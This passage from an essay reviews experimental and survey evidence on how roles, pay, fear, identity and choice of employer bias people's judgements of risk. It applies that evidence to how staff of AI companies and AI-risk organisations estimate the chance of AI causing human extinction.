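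Unlike a survey of working lawyers, this experiment assigned people to sides at random. Other researchers had already found that lawyers predict too many wins for their own side, but lawyers partly choose whom they work for, so they may have believed in the case before they took it. AI staff also choose their employers, so any differences in their beliefs may likewise have existed before they took the job.

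### Affiliation and pay

Critics usually suspect that money biases staff at AI companies, but at non-profits they more often suspect loyalty. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the effects of the two.

In their first experiment, they gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five difficult cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had good reason to be careful. They knew that the study concerned auditor independence and bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which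 had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, by Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues, reports two experiments, with 331 participants in total, which also found that a client's interests can sway people who value businesses.

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients in public, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. Moore and colleagues asked them to make the private estimate as impartial as they could, and paid a $3 bonus to anyone who came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

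The agents had good reason to drop the partisan figure at that point, since only the experimenter would see what they wrote. Most of them kept it, which suggests that they believed it. They also knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

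Moore and colleagues paid some agents a flat fee, others according to how well their client did, and others with the chance of future business from the client. The bias in private estimates did not differ significantly between the three groups. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a biased estimate, gave one. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the same flat fee, but some never met their clients while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and meeting the client made no significant difference.

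These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The second experiment had 56 agents, or about nine per combination of side and pay scheme, so even a fairly large effect of pay could have gone undetected. The sums were also only a few dollars. Agents had seen their client's valuation before giving their own, so some of the bias may have come from anchoring on that number, although the effect of taking a side remained after Moore and colleagues adjusted for it.

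Even so, the results count against the common assumption that people's judgement is biased in proportion to their pay. Agents paid a fixed fee were biased too, and they resemble a researcher at a charity more than an engineer with shares. If affiliation alone is enough to cause bias, turning down a higher salary elsewhere does not make the staff of an AI-risk non-profit neutral.

In *Self-Persuasion: Evidence from Field Experiments at International Debating Competitions*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied people who argue often and take it seriously, at competitions that assign teams to a side at random. The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in its merits. The effects were smaller than those found in earlier laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had heard the other side's arguments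 for an hour, and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

Debaters who are assigned a side are the closest parallel to people who speak for organisations in public. Like those debaters, a policy officer may spend her week preparing the case that AI could kill everyone, and a lobbyist may spend his preparing the case that such talk is nonsense. Regular public debates between them may bring their beliefs together less than one would hope.

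### Fear pushes the other way

People who warn of extinction expect to die too if they are right, so they have a strong reason to hope they are wrong. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants on how people judge evidence about something they dread.

Subjects had to identify patterns that were hard to make out. Some patterns meant that the subject might get an electric shock or, in other versions of the experiment, lose money. Subjects identified these threatening patterns less accurately than the others. This wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. It disappeared when the patterns meant a possible gain of money instead of a loss.

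If people reason about AI in the same way, those who expect catastrophe should err by underestimating it. The bias should be strong and hard to remove, because the evidence about superintelligence is very ambiguous and extra effort doesn't make it much clearer. An alignment researcher who privately gives a 20% chance of extinction has reached that estimate despite wanting a lower one. Everyone else who would die also wants the risk to be low, including people who dismiss it. Those people have either given in to that wish more or have a better reason for their confidence.

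In this design, the fear of losing money distorted what people saw, but the hope of winning it did not. This is relevant to the claim that owning shares in an AI company makes people believe convenient things. But an employee who already counts her shares as her own may well experience bad news as a threatened loss, so the result doesn't show that shareholding employees are unbiased.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on fear to keep judgement sober. First, Engelmann and colleagues measured an average, and some people imagine the worst when most would avoid thinking about it. Those people may be the ones who choose to work on AI risk. Second, someone waiting for a shock can do little about it, whereas a person who works on AI risk may feel that her worry is useful because it keeps her working on something that could help. For her, a comforting belief would have a drawback that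 it did not have for the laboratory subjects.

### Identity and new technology

Few people have money or a job that depends on whether a new technology is dangerous, but many have a worldview that the technology fits or conflicts with. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) studied more than 1,800 Americans at a time when most had heard little about nanotechnology. Some subjects learned only what it was, and others also read a balanced account of its possible benefits and risks.

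Reading a balanced account of the technology divided people with opposite cultural outlooks, who judged it much alike when they had not read one. Among those who read the account, about 86% of people who favoured individual enterprise and respected hierarchy thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23% of those who favoured equality and collective action. Each group seems to have taken from the same text what fitted its view of industry.

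Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, brought this kind of research to AI, with two online experiments in Germany. They measured people's attitudes to AI and then showed them the results of an invented evaluation. This is one of the tables from the first experiment, about applications for parking permits:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
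|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

Hemesath and Tepe showed some respondents figures in which AI satisfied 83% of its applicants and clerks satisfied 78%. AI did better, although the clerks had more satisfied applicants in total because they handled more applications. Other respondents saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, or a neutral version that compared Municipality A with Municipality B. If attitudes to AI affect how people read the numbers, those attitudes should matter only when the labels mention AI.

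The 1,692 respondents roughly followed this pattern. Compared with people who saw the neutral labels, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fitted their attitude very well, and more than 20 points less likely when it clashed badly. Attitudes to AI had no effect on how people read the neutral tables. A second experiment with 2,464 respondents found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, people did worse when the answer was unwelcome but no better when it was welcome.

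Views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had much less influence, except in the case of the prisoners. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that general attitudes to AI are more emotional. They had also planned to measure views on regulation with several questions, but the answers were so weakly correlated that they kept only one, which makes the measure crude.

This experiment concerns what AI systems do for a town hall, and it didn't ask respondents to consider extinction. The main analysis also pools people who like AI with people who fear it, so it doesn't show which group misread the numbers more. The respondents were ordinary members of the public, but experts may not do better. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, notes that motives can steer slow, careful thought as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence by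 whether they liked the conclusion. He adds that this should make us humble, unless we notice it only in people who disagree with us.

### Motive or prior belief?

Many of these results have another explanation that predates most of the experiments. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s had reinterpreted all the evidence for motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. They argued that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible.

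Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) renewed the objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In a typical study, people with different political identities judge the same evidence and disagree about how good it is. But researchers don't randomly assign these identities, and people with different identities also have different prior beliefs. Even a perfectly rational person trusts a study less when its results are surprising given their prior beliefs, so the disagreement could arise without motivated reasoning.

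Suppose Anna is 90% sure that an AI system is dangerous, and Ben is 10% sure. A report finds it safe. Before reading it, both think there is a 50% chance that the report is sound. A sound report would be right 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, Ben should now think it about 62% likely that the report is sound, and Anna about 26%. Anna will call the report poor work and Ben will call it good, even though neither of them wanted a particular conclusion to be true.

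The German study is open to this objection. Its neutral tables rule out one group simply being worse at arithmetic, but they don't give people who like AI and people who fear it the same expectations. In the first experiment only 52% of answers were correct, barely better than guessing. Many respondents probably didn't work out the percentages, and someone guessing whether clerks or AI did better will sensibly rely on what she already thinks of AI. Hemesath and Tepe concede part of this, saying that people may treat the table as a signal from a source of uncertain quality. Giving the table less weight would then be less irrational. They propose that future researchers vary who is supposed to have produced it.

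Andrew Little, a political scientist, has shown formally why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a man would see a 20% chance of some danger, or odds of 1 to 4, if he had no stake in the matter. Because he wants the danger to be real, he triples the odds to 3 to 4. New evidence then doubles them to 3 to 2, a 60% chance. A woman with no such wish who started at 3 to 4 for other reasons would also reach 60% on the same evidence, so their responses to evidence can't show which of them has the motive.

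According to Hemesath and Tepe, Little also models a person whose motivated reasoning applies to the evidence itself, and who sometimes rejects outright a signal that would lead to a less pleasant belief. An experiment could detect this, because the person would respond differently to good and bad news of the same strength. But the experimenter must know that the two pieces of news are equally strong and credible to that person, which is difficult to ensure for something like AI risk.

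Assigning the motive at random is the best way to answer the objection. Before Spamann gave out the roles, the students he would assign to the government's side and to the defendant's had the same beliefs on average, as did the groups of auditors, agents and debaters. Prior beliefs therefore cannot explain the gaps that later opened between the groups, or why Engelmann's subjects missed a pattern more often when it threatened them.

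Random assignment still leaves some doubt about whether a motive caused the bias. Spamann calls it "role-induced bias" rather than "motivated reasoning" because it persists after people have given up the role and, with it, any reason to favour one side. A student who has spent half an hour collecting arguments for the defendant will recall those arguments most easily. If she doesn't fully allow for how one-sided her search was, she'll be biased even without a motive to favour the defendant.

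If staff are biased because they want a conclusion to be true, an AI organisation should be able to reduce the bias by removing the reward, for example by letting staff keep their shares whatever they say. That would achieve little if the bias comes from preparing only one side of the argument, in which case it would make more sense to have staff occasionally argue the other side. The success of the exercise in which disputants listed weaknesses in their own case fits the second explanation somewhat better, since it changed what they were thinking about while their incentives stayed the same.

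### Doubts about cognitive dissonance

Moore and colleagues explained the weak effect of pay with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs and often change the beliefs to fit. On their account, an agent paid to argue for a client can tell himself that he did it for the money, while an agent without that excuse is more likely to decide that he meant what he said.

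In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a very dull task and then paid them to tell the next person that it was interesting. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who received $20. If the same effect applies to AI advocacy, a badly paid campaigner would come to believe his message more strongly than a well-paid lobbyist would.

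In the usual modern version of the test, known as induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Experimenters make some of them feel that they chose to write it and give the rest no choice. Those who felt free should change their minds more, because they can't blame anyone else. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran the test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Free choice made no significant difference to attitudes.

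But students who wrote the essay, whether or not they felt free to refuse, ended up more favourable to its conclusion than students who wrote about something neutral. This fits the results for debaters and law students, who also moved towards a position by arguing for it. The replication undermines the claim that this shift depends on having nobody else to blame, and therefore also the prediction about badly paid campaigners. It also leaves little support for Moore and colleagues' explanation of their result on pay, though the result doesn't depend on that explanation.

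Akerlof and Dickens also based their model of workers in dangerous jobs on cognitive dissonance. Vaidis and colleagues tested only one classic dissonance procedure, in which people write an essay in favor of something they oppose, and a worker's fear of an accident is closer to the fear of electric shocks in Engelmann's experiments. The version of the model in which people push away a frightening thought therefore still has experimental support, but there is much less for the version in which an underpaid idealist exaggerates the danger to justify her sacrifice.

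### From the laboratory to an AI organisation

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. The main exceptions were the auditors and debaters. The effects among them were fairly small, which may mean that experience reduces motivated reasoning. No participants were AI researchers judging a question in their own field.

The stakes were also tiny. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the subjects, and an agent in the company sale could earn $3 for an accurate estimate. An employee of a frontier AI company may have shares worth many times her salary. Moore and colleagues found no sign that larger sums produce larger biases, but they tested only a small range, and results from a few dollars can't show what a few million would do. Kunda's review suggests that larger stakes could also make people more careful, though the debaters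 didn't improve when the reward for accuracy went up tenfold.

The experiments assigned subjects to a side at random, and the subjects held it for only hours or days. Random assignment makes the results convincing, but it also removes selection, which in a real organisation could easily matter more than anything that happens after the first day of work. Staff choose their side and may stay for a decade among colleagues who made the same choice. But staff also keep learning. A researcher who expected her company's next model to be dangerous will eventually see how it behaves in tests, while a student who argued one case for ten minutes had no similar chance to check her beliefs.

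None of these experiments randomly assigned anyone to a job at an AI organisation. An AI safety fellowship with 100 equally good applicants for 50 places could run such an experiment by choosing fellows by lottery and asking all 100 applicants to estimate the risk before the draw, a year later and five years later. If the fellows' estimates rose and the other applicants' did not, selection could not be the reason, because chance decided who became a fellow. But the fellows would also have learned more about AI, so the organisers would need to test whether their forecasts of things that can be checked within a year or two, such as safety test results, had become more accurate or only more alarming.

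## Surveys of specialists in chemicals, nuclear waste and other hazards

Researchers have compared specialists in the same field who chose different employers. In surveys about chemicals and nuclear waste, industry scientists tend to see less danger than university scientists. The reason for this difference is harder to establish, because scientists are not randomly assigned to employers.

### The gap between employers

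In the late 1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a standard for identifying substances that cause cancer. Frances Lynn, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, read the responses and suspected that seemingly technical disagreements followed people's politics and where they worked. Lynn tested this in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (1986) by interviewing 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who control health hazards in workplaces.

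She asked whether a substance that conclusively causes tumours in laboratory animals should count as a risk to humans. Among government scientists, 69% said yes, compared with 52% at universities and 27% in industry. She also asked whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm, and 80% of industry scientists said yes, compared with 37% in government. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence either way, so scientists' preferences could easily influence their answers.

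The gaps remained after Lynn controlled for age, region, religion and family background. Her sampling may have widened them a little. She drew industry physicians from a professional association's membership list, but relied on department and agency heads to suggest academic and government physicians, and those heads may have thought first of people who agreed with them. The industry scientists differed from their colleagues more about how much danger there was than about whether to pay to prevent it. Most wanted to keep the existing rules protecting workers from cancer, and 89% favoured reducing cancer risks even if prices rose.

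Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992) and received 170 replies. One item was the statement that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same statement to 150 Canadian toxicologists in *Intuitive Toxicology II* and to 312 British ones in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). Both follow-ups also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical is, in general, a reliable predictor of a human's.

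| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Britain) | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones (Canada) | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones (Britain) | 52% | 37% | 50% |

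The gap between industry and universities on the cancer statement was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. In groups this small, a gap as large as Canada's or Britain's would appear by chance more than one time in ten even if employers made no difference. Chance is less likely to produce gaps in the same direction in all three countries. But only 31% of the Canadian society's members and 36% of the British society's replied, and nonresponse could have distorted the comparison if, for example, the most worried academics were especially keen to take part.

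*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) analysed the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and waste. Those at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories. Biologists and other life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the association with employer held independently of field. The differences were statistically significant but could still be small, because a gap of about six percentage points is enough for significance when a sample of 1,011 is split in half.

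Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, describe what appears to be the same sample: 570 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and 441 in New Mexico, about two-thirds of those they wrote to. Both states had large federal facilities that produced or used nuclear materials. This may explain why federal scientists sided with scientists at private laboratories, whereas the government scientists in Lynn's study were the most cautious group. A government can both handle a hazard and regulate it, and scientists' views may depend on which of these their employer does.

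In *Policymakers and stakeholders' perceptions of science-driven nuclear energy policy*, Li, Brossard and colleagues (2018) grouped 137 people involved in American nuclear policy by employer. They asked how strongly scientific evidence drives policy, not how dangerous nuclear power is. They put advocacy groups and energy companies in a single category because both enter politics to promote an interest. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it would hide any disagreement between campaigners and the industry they campaign against.

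### Doubting only the bad news

When asked about animal tests in general, industry toxicologists in Canada trusted them about as much as anyone, and those in Britain trusted them more than academics did. Both groups of industry toxicologists were less confident when asked about a test that had found cancer. In Britain, their agreement that the animal results could be trusted fell from 52% to 30%, while academics' agreement barely changed. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report the same pattern among the Americans in a shorter article, also called *Intuitive Toxicology*.

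Industry toxicologists seem to accept animal tests until a product tests positive, which looks like motivated reasoning. But there is also a legitimate reason to trust a negative result more than a positive one. Laboratory animals receive enormous doses, which may cause tumours that ordinary exposure would not. Suppose 10% of chemicals cause cancer in humans, and a test flags 90% of those but also 40% of the harmless ones. A negative result lowers the chance that a chemical causes cancer from 10% to about 2%, while a positive result raises it only to 20%. A toxicologist who believed those figures could reasonably consider animal tests useful and still doubt that most chemicals that test positive cause cancer in humans.

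About 86% of British toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate human risk because some tumours result from effects that occur only at high doses. Government toxicologists, who had no product to defend, also became more doubtful when a study found cancer, by 15 points in Britain and 12 in Canada. The employer's interest can therefore explain at most the extra doubt in industry compared with government, which was 7 points in Britain and 14 in Canada.

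### Did the views come before the job?

People may choose employers who suit their views, and Lynn's data on politics fit this explanation well. In the 1980 presidential election, 74% of her industry scientists had voted for Ronald Reagan, who went on to attack environmental regulation. Of the scientists who believed in thresholds, or safe doses, 63% had voted for him, compared with 31% of those who didn't believe in them. Most people presumably don't choose their party because of their employer, so conservative scientists may have been drawn both to industry and to a belief in thresholds.

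If politics explained the gap, Reagan voters in industry should agree with Reagan voters in government. But Lynn's comparison of votes with views on thresholds included only 75 people, too few to divide much further. Politics also seems to matter less for nuclear waste. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important indicator of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists.

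Selection could easily produce gaps as large as Lynn's. On the question about animal tumours, the odds of agreeing were six times as high for government scientists as for industry scientists. In the earlier hypothetical hiring example, recruitment alone multiplied the odds of concern by six. If government and industry each attracted the people who suited them, each would need to shift the odds by a factor of only about 2.5, in opposite directions, to produce the same gap.

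In the British survey, academics were more likely than industry staff to see a moderate or high risk in chemical pollution at work and in prescription drugs, which industry staff might play down out of self-interest. But academics were also more likely to see such a risk in alcohol and suntanning, by more than 15 points each. Working for a chemical company gives people little reason to want suntanning to be safe. It seems more likely that industry attracts people who worry less about hazards in general. Such people clearly exist, since the Canadian toxicologists who saw more risk in nuclear power also tended to see more in street drugs.

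Sex differences explain little of the gap between employers. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards in the British survey as riskier than men did, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry staff. Even if women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, their larger share among academics would account for only about 3 points of the gap. Sex differences could matter more for nuclear waste. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* reports that male scientists in Colorado and New Mexico saw substantially less nuclear risk than female scientists, and that differences in scientific training did not explain this.

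### Do industry scientists know something the others don't?

People also learn different things in different jobs. The British toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing, those in government had more of assessing risk, and the academics had spent more time on research and in vitro experiments. Slovic and colleagues conclude that they cannot identify the causes of the employer gap because so many differences overlap.

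The British survey gives some reason to doubt that industry toxicologists are less alarmed because they know the tests better. It showed all respondents a summary of four rodent studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Toxicologists who had spent more years on experiments, or who often worked with animals, tended to see stronger evidence. If knowing the tests made people less alarmed, one would expect the opposite. The correlations were weak, below 0.2, and reading a rodent study is different from deciding what it means for humans.

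The exercise also showed how much toxicologists could honestly disagree. A panel of the US National Toxicology Program had already judged the same studies, and only 8 of the 312 British toxicologists matched its majority on all four. Researchers could use the panel as a benchmark and compare the errors by employer. If industry staff usually saw less evidence than the panel and academics came close, that would suggest a bias in industry. If academics usually saw more, that would suggest a bias among them too. Without such a comparison, Kraus and colleagues assume too much when they call the employer gap "affiliation bias".

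Some of the gap may reflect differences about how cautious to be rather than about facts. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, distinguish what a scientist believes about low doses of radiation from what she would assume when setting a safety limit. She might think a small dose is probably harmless and still want regulators to treat it as harmful, in case she is wrong. Lynn asked whether a substance "should be considered" a carcinogen, so respondents could have answered with either their belief or the assumption they wanted regulators to make. The toxicologists' question is more factual, but two scientists who both put the chance at 70% could still give opposite answers if they disagree about how sure is "reasonably sure".

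### Following people from one job to the next

These surveys compare different people at one point in time. To learn whether a new employer changes people's views, researchers could survey toxicology students before they look for work, and again two and five years later. If students who went on to work for different kinds of employers already disagreed before they were hired, and the gap did not grow, that would point to selection.

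If the gap appeared only after industry staff started work, the forecasting check suggested for AI safety fellows would help to show whether they had learned something true. Loyalty or pay would be a more likely cause if their views changed mainly about their employer's own products and the change faded after they left.

People who choose to leave are poor subjects for this test, because they may have left because they changed their minds. It would be better to follow staff whose laboratory closes for financial reasons. Some would find work in industry and others at universities. They would still have some choice about where to go, but a change of view would not have prompted the move.

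### Why enthusiasts see less risk

People can start a job already believing that a technology's risks are low without having thought much about them. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that people who judge a technology more beneficial also tend to judge it less risky, and they linked both judgements to how much people like the technology. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues showed experimentally that one judgement can affect the other. People who read that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks lower, although the text contained no information about them.

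If specialists who favour a technology also tend to see less danger in it, an employer that recruits enthusiasts will end up with staff who see little danger, even if it never asks applicants about danger. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* claims that emotion and values influence scientists' judgements of risk too, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Among the Canadian toxicologists, those who agreed more strongly that chemicals had improved health more than harmed it gave lower average risk ratings across 38 hazards. The correlation was −0.34, so agreement accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings.

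This is only moderate support, because the statement weighs benefit against harm. Someone who thinks chemicals do little harm will tend to agree with it whatever she thinks of the benefits. A better question would ask about benefits alone. AI researchers who expect AI both to cure diseases and to threaten human survival don't fit the usual pattern. Something else may distort their view of the danger, but a simple dislike of the technology probably doesn't.

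### Employers that talk about danger

These surveys mostly find that industry staff judge risks to be lower than others do, whereas some staff of frontier AI companies judge the risk from AI to be very high. If AI companies affected their staff as chemical companies seem to, those warnings would deserve extra weight, because they would come from people under pressure to be reassuring. But selection may work differently in AI, because fear of AI is a common reason for joining a company like Anthropic, whereas few people join a chemical company out of fear of chemicals.

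Nuclear weapons laboratories may be a closer parallel. For *Public perspectives of nuclear weapons in the post-cold war environment*, Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke surveyed 1,226 technical staff at four US national laboratories and 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises nuclear programmes. Majorities of both groups thought the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war, proliferation and nuclear terrorism more likely. A weapons scientist can believe this without blaming his own laboratory, and the danger gives him a good reason to do his work. Coxon described a similar outlook at Anthropic. A survey of AI staff would therefore need separate questions about the danger from AI in general and from the systems their own company builds.

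## Surveys of AI researchers

The clearest contrast between employers in the field of AI risk comes from a small survey in May 2021, reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent it to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, including MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The first question asked how likely the future was to turn out drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical research on AI safety. The second asked how likely this was to happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

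Forty-four people replied. Of the 27 who named their employer, five worked at MIRI.

| Cause of a drastically worse future | MIRI staff (5) | Staff of other named employers (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety research, mean | 70% | 19% |
| Too little safety research, median | 80% | 10% |
| AI not doing what deployers wanted, mean | 80% | 28% |
| AI not doing what deployers wanted, median | 70% | 26% |

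Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, so this mostly compares MIRI with other groups that took the risk seriously. The gap could also be smaller than it looks. Bensinger had written to 17 people at MIRI, and if the 12 who didn't identify themselves as MIRI staff would have averaged 20% on the first question, the whole team's mean would have been about 35%. Some of those 12 may have replied without naming their employer. The 17 people who left the employer question blank must have averaged about 33%, compared with 19% for people who named an employer other than MIRI.

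Even if the gap is as large as it looks, five answers are too few to explain it. MIRI may have hired people who were already pessimistic, or its staff may have talked each other into pessimism. To tell these apart, Bensinger would have needed each person's estimate from the day they joined, or at least enough staff to compare recruits with veterans. Splitting five people by length of service gives groups of two and three, so one unusual recruit could reverse the result. Even with hundreds of staff, veterans could be more pessimistic than recruits because less pessimistic colleagues had left, as in the earlier hiring example, rather than because staff had influenced each other.

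In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a more than 10% chance of an outcome close to the one in his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did (58%). He thought the field had partly changed since 2017, but he also came to doubt his original claim. He warned that some respondents may have given higher answers because they knew he was worried. A commenter on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* noticed that the estimates were higher than in other surveys of similar people, and could not find a convincing reason.

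Selection can also affect a whole field, whatever any one employer does. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the blogger titotal pointed out that people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

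### Does knowledge lead to concern?

If the evidence persuades people, those who know it best should be the most worried. Field (2025) tested this prediction in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

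Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two groups overlapped on some points. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

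Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. Of those who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated if they knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. That correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

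Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from rejecting it. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. Field's list of terms makes this a particular problem because it included coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 idea about what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Anyone who knows that term well has probably spent time reading people who think AI is very dangerous.

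The same reasoning could be used against people who worry about AI risk. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could infer from this that their fear comes from not knowing how the systems work, but that inference would be no better than Field's.

A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Field's average scores for this group all match whole numbers divided by seven, so they probably come from seven people. The group disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. If their knowledge of instrumental convergence was also, for example, 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship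 in AI safety that also funded the survey, so they had chosen the subject before Field measured what they knew about it.

Field ran an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Their views hardly changed, and the warnings had no clearly different effect from the article. This is weak evidence against the idea that people are unconcerned only because they haven't seen the arguments. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, and reading an extract for five minutes is very different from studying the arguments for months. A lottery for places on an AI safety fellowship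 would again be a fairer test.

### Who answers the questionnaire?

If concern about extinction came only from selection by worried organisations, AI researchers in general should show little of it. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023, it asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%.

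*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives the median answer to the extinction question as 10% and the mean as 18%. It dates the results' publication to September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The increase in the median may exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a small share of respondents moving from 5% to 10% can move the median with them. The mean rose by only about two points.

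If the respondents resemble other researchers, these figures show that concern extends well beyond the staff of AI-risk non-profits. But only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, so nonresponse bias could have inflated the estimates considerably.

Suppose a survey team invites 10,000 researchers and 1,000 reply, of whom 400, or 40%, are concerned about extinction. Suppose also that concerned researchers are three times as likely to reply as the rest. With these numbers, about 22% of the concerned researchers replied and about 7.3% of the others. The invited group therefore included about 1,820 concerned researchers and 8,180 others, so the true share of concerned researchers is about 18%, less than half the 40% found among respondents.

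The general rule is:

true odds of concern = observed odds ÷ how many times as likely concerned people are to reply

An observed 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Dividing by three gives 2 to 9, or 18%.

| Concerned researchers' chance of replying, compared with others' | True share if 40% of respondents are concerned |
|---|---|
| One-third as high | 67% |
| The same | 40% |
| Twice as high | 25% |
| Three times as high | 18% |

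Without any assumptions about the researchers who didn't reply, we can conclude only that the true share lies between 4% and 94%. Realistically it must be much closer to the middle, but the width of the range shows how much any estimate depends on those assumptions.

Even a large response bias would not fully explain AI Impacts' result. At least half of the respondents in December 2024 gave a chance of 10% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as others, they would still make up about a quarter of everyone contacted. They would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply for their true share to fall below a tenth. That difference seems too large for a general survey about the future of AI, so it's hard to believe that the concern exists only inside organisations that hire for it.

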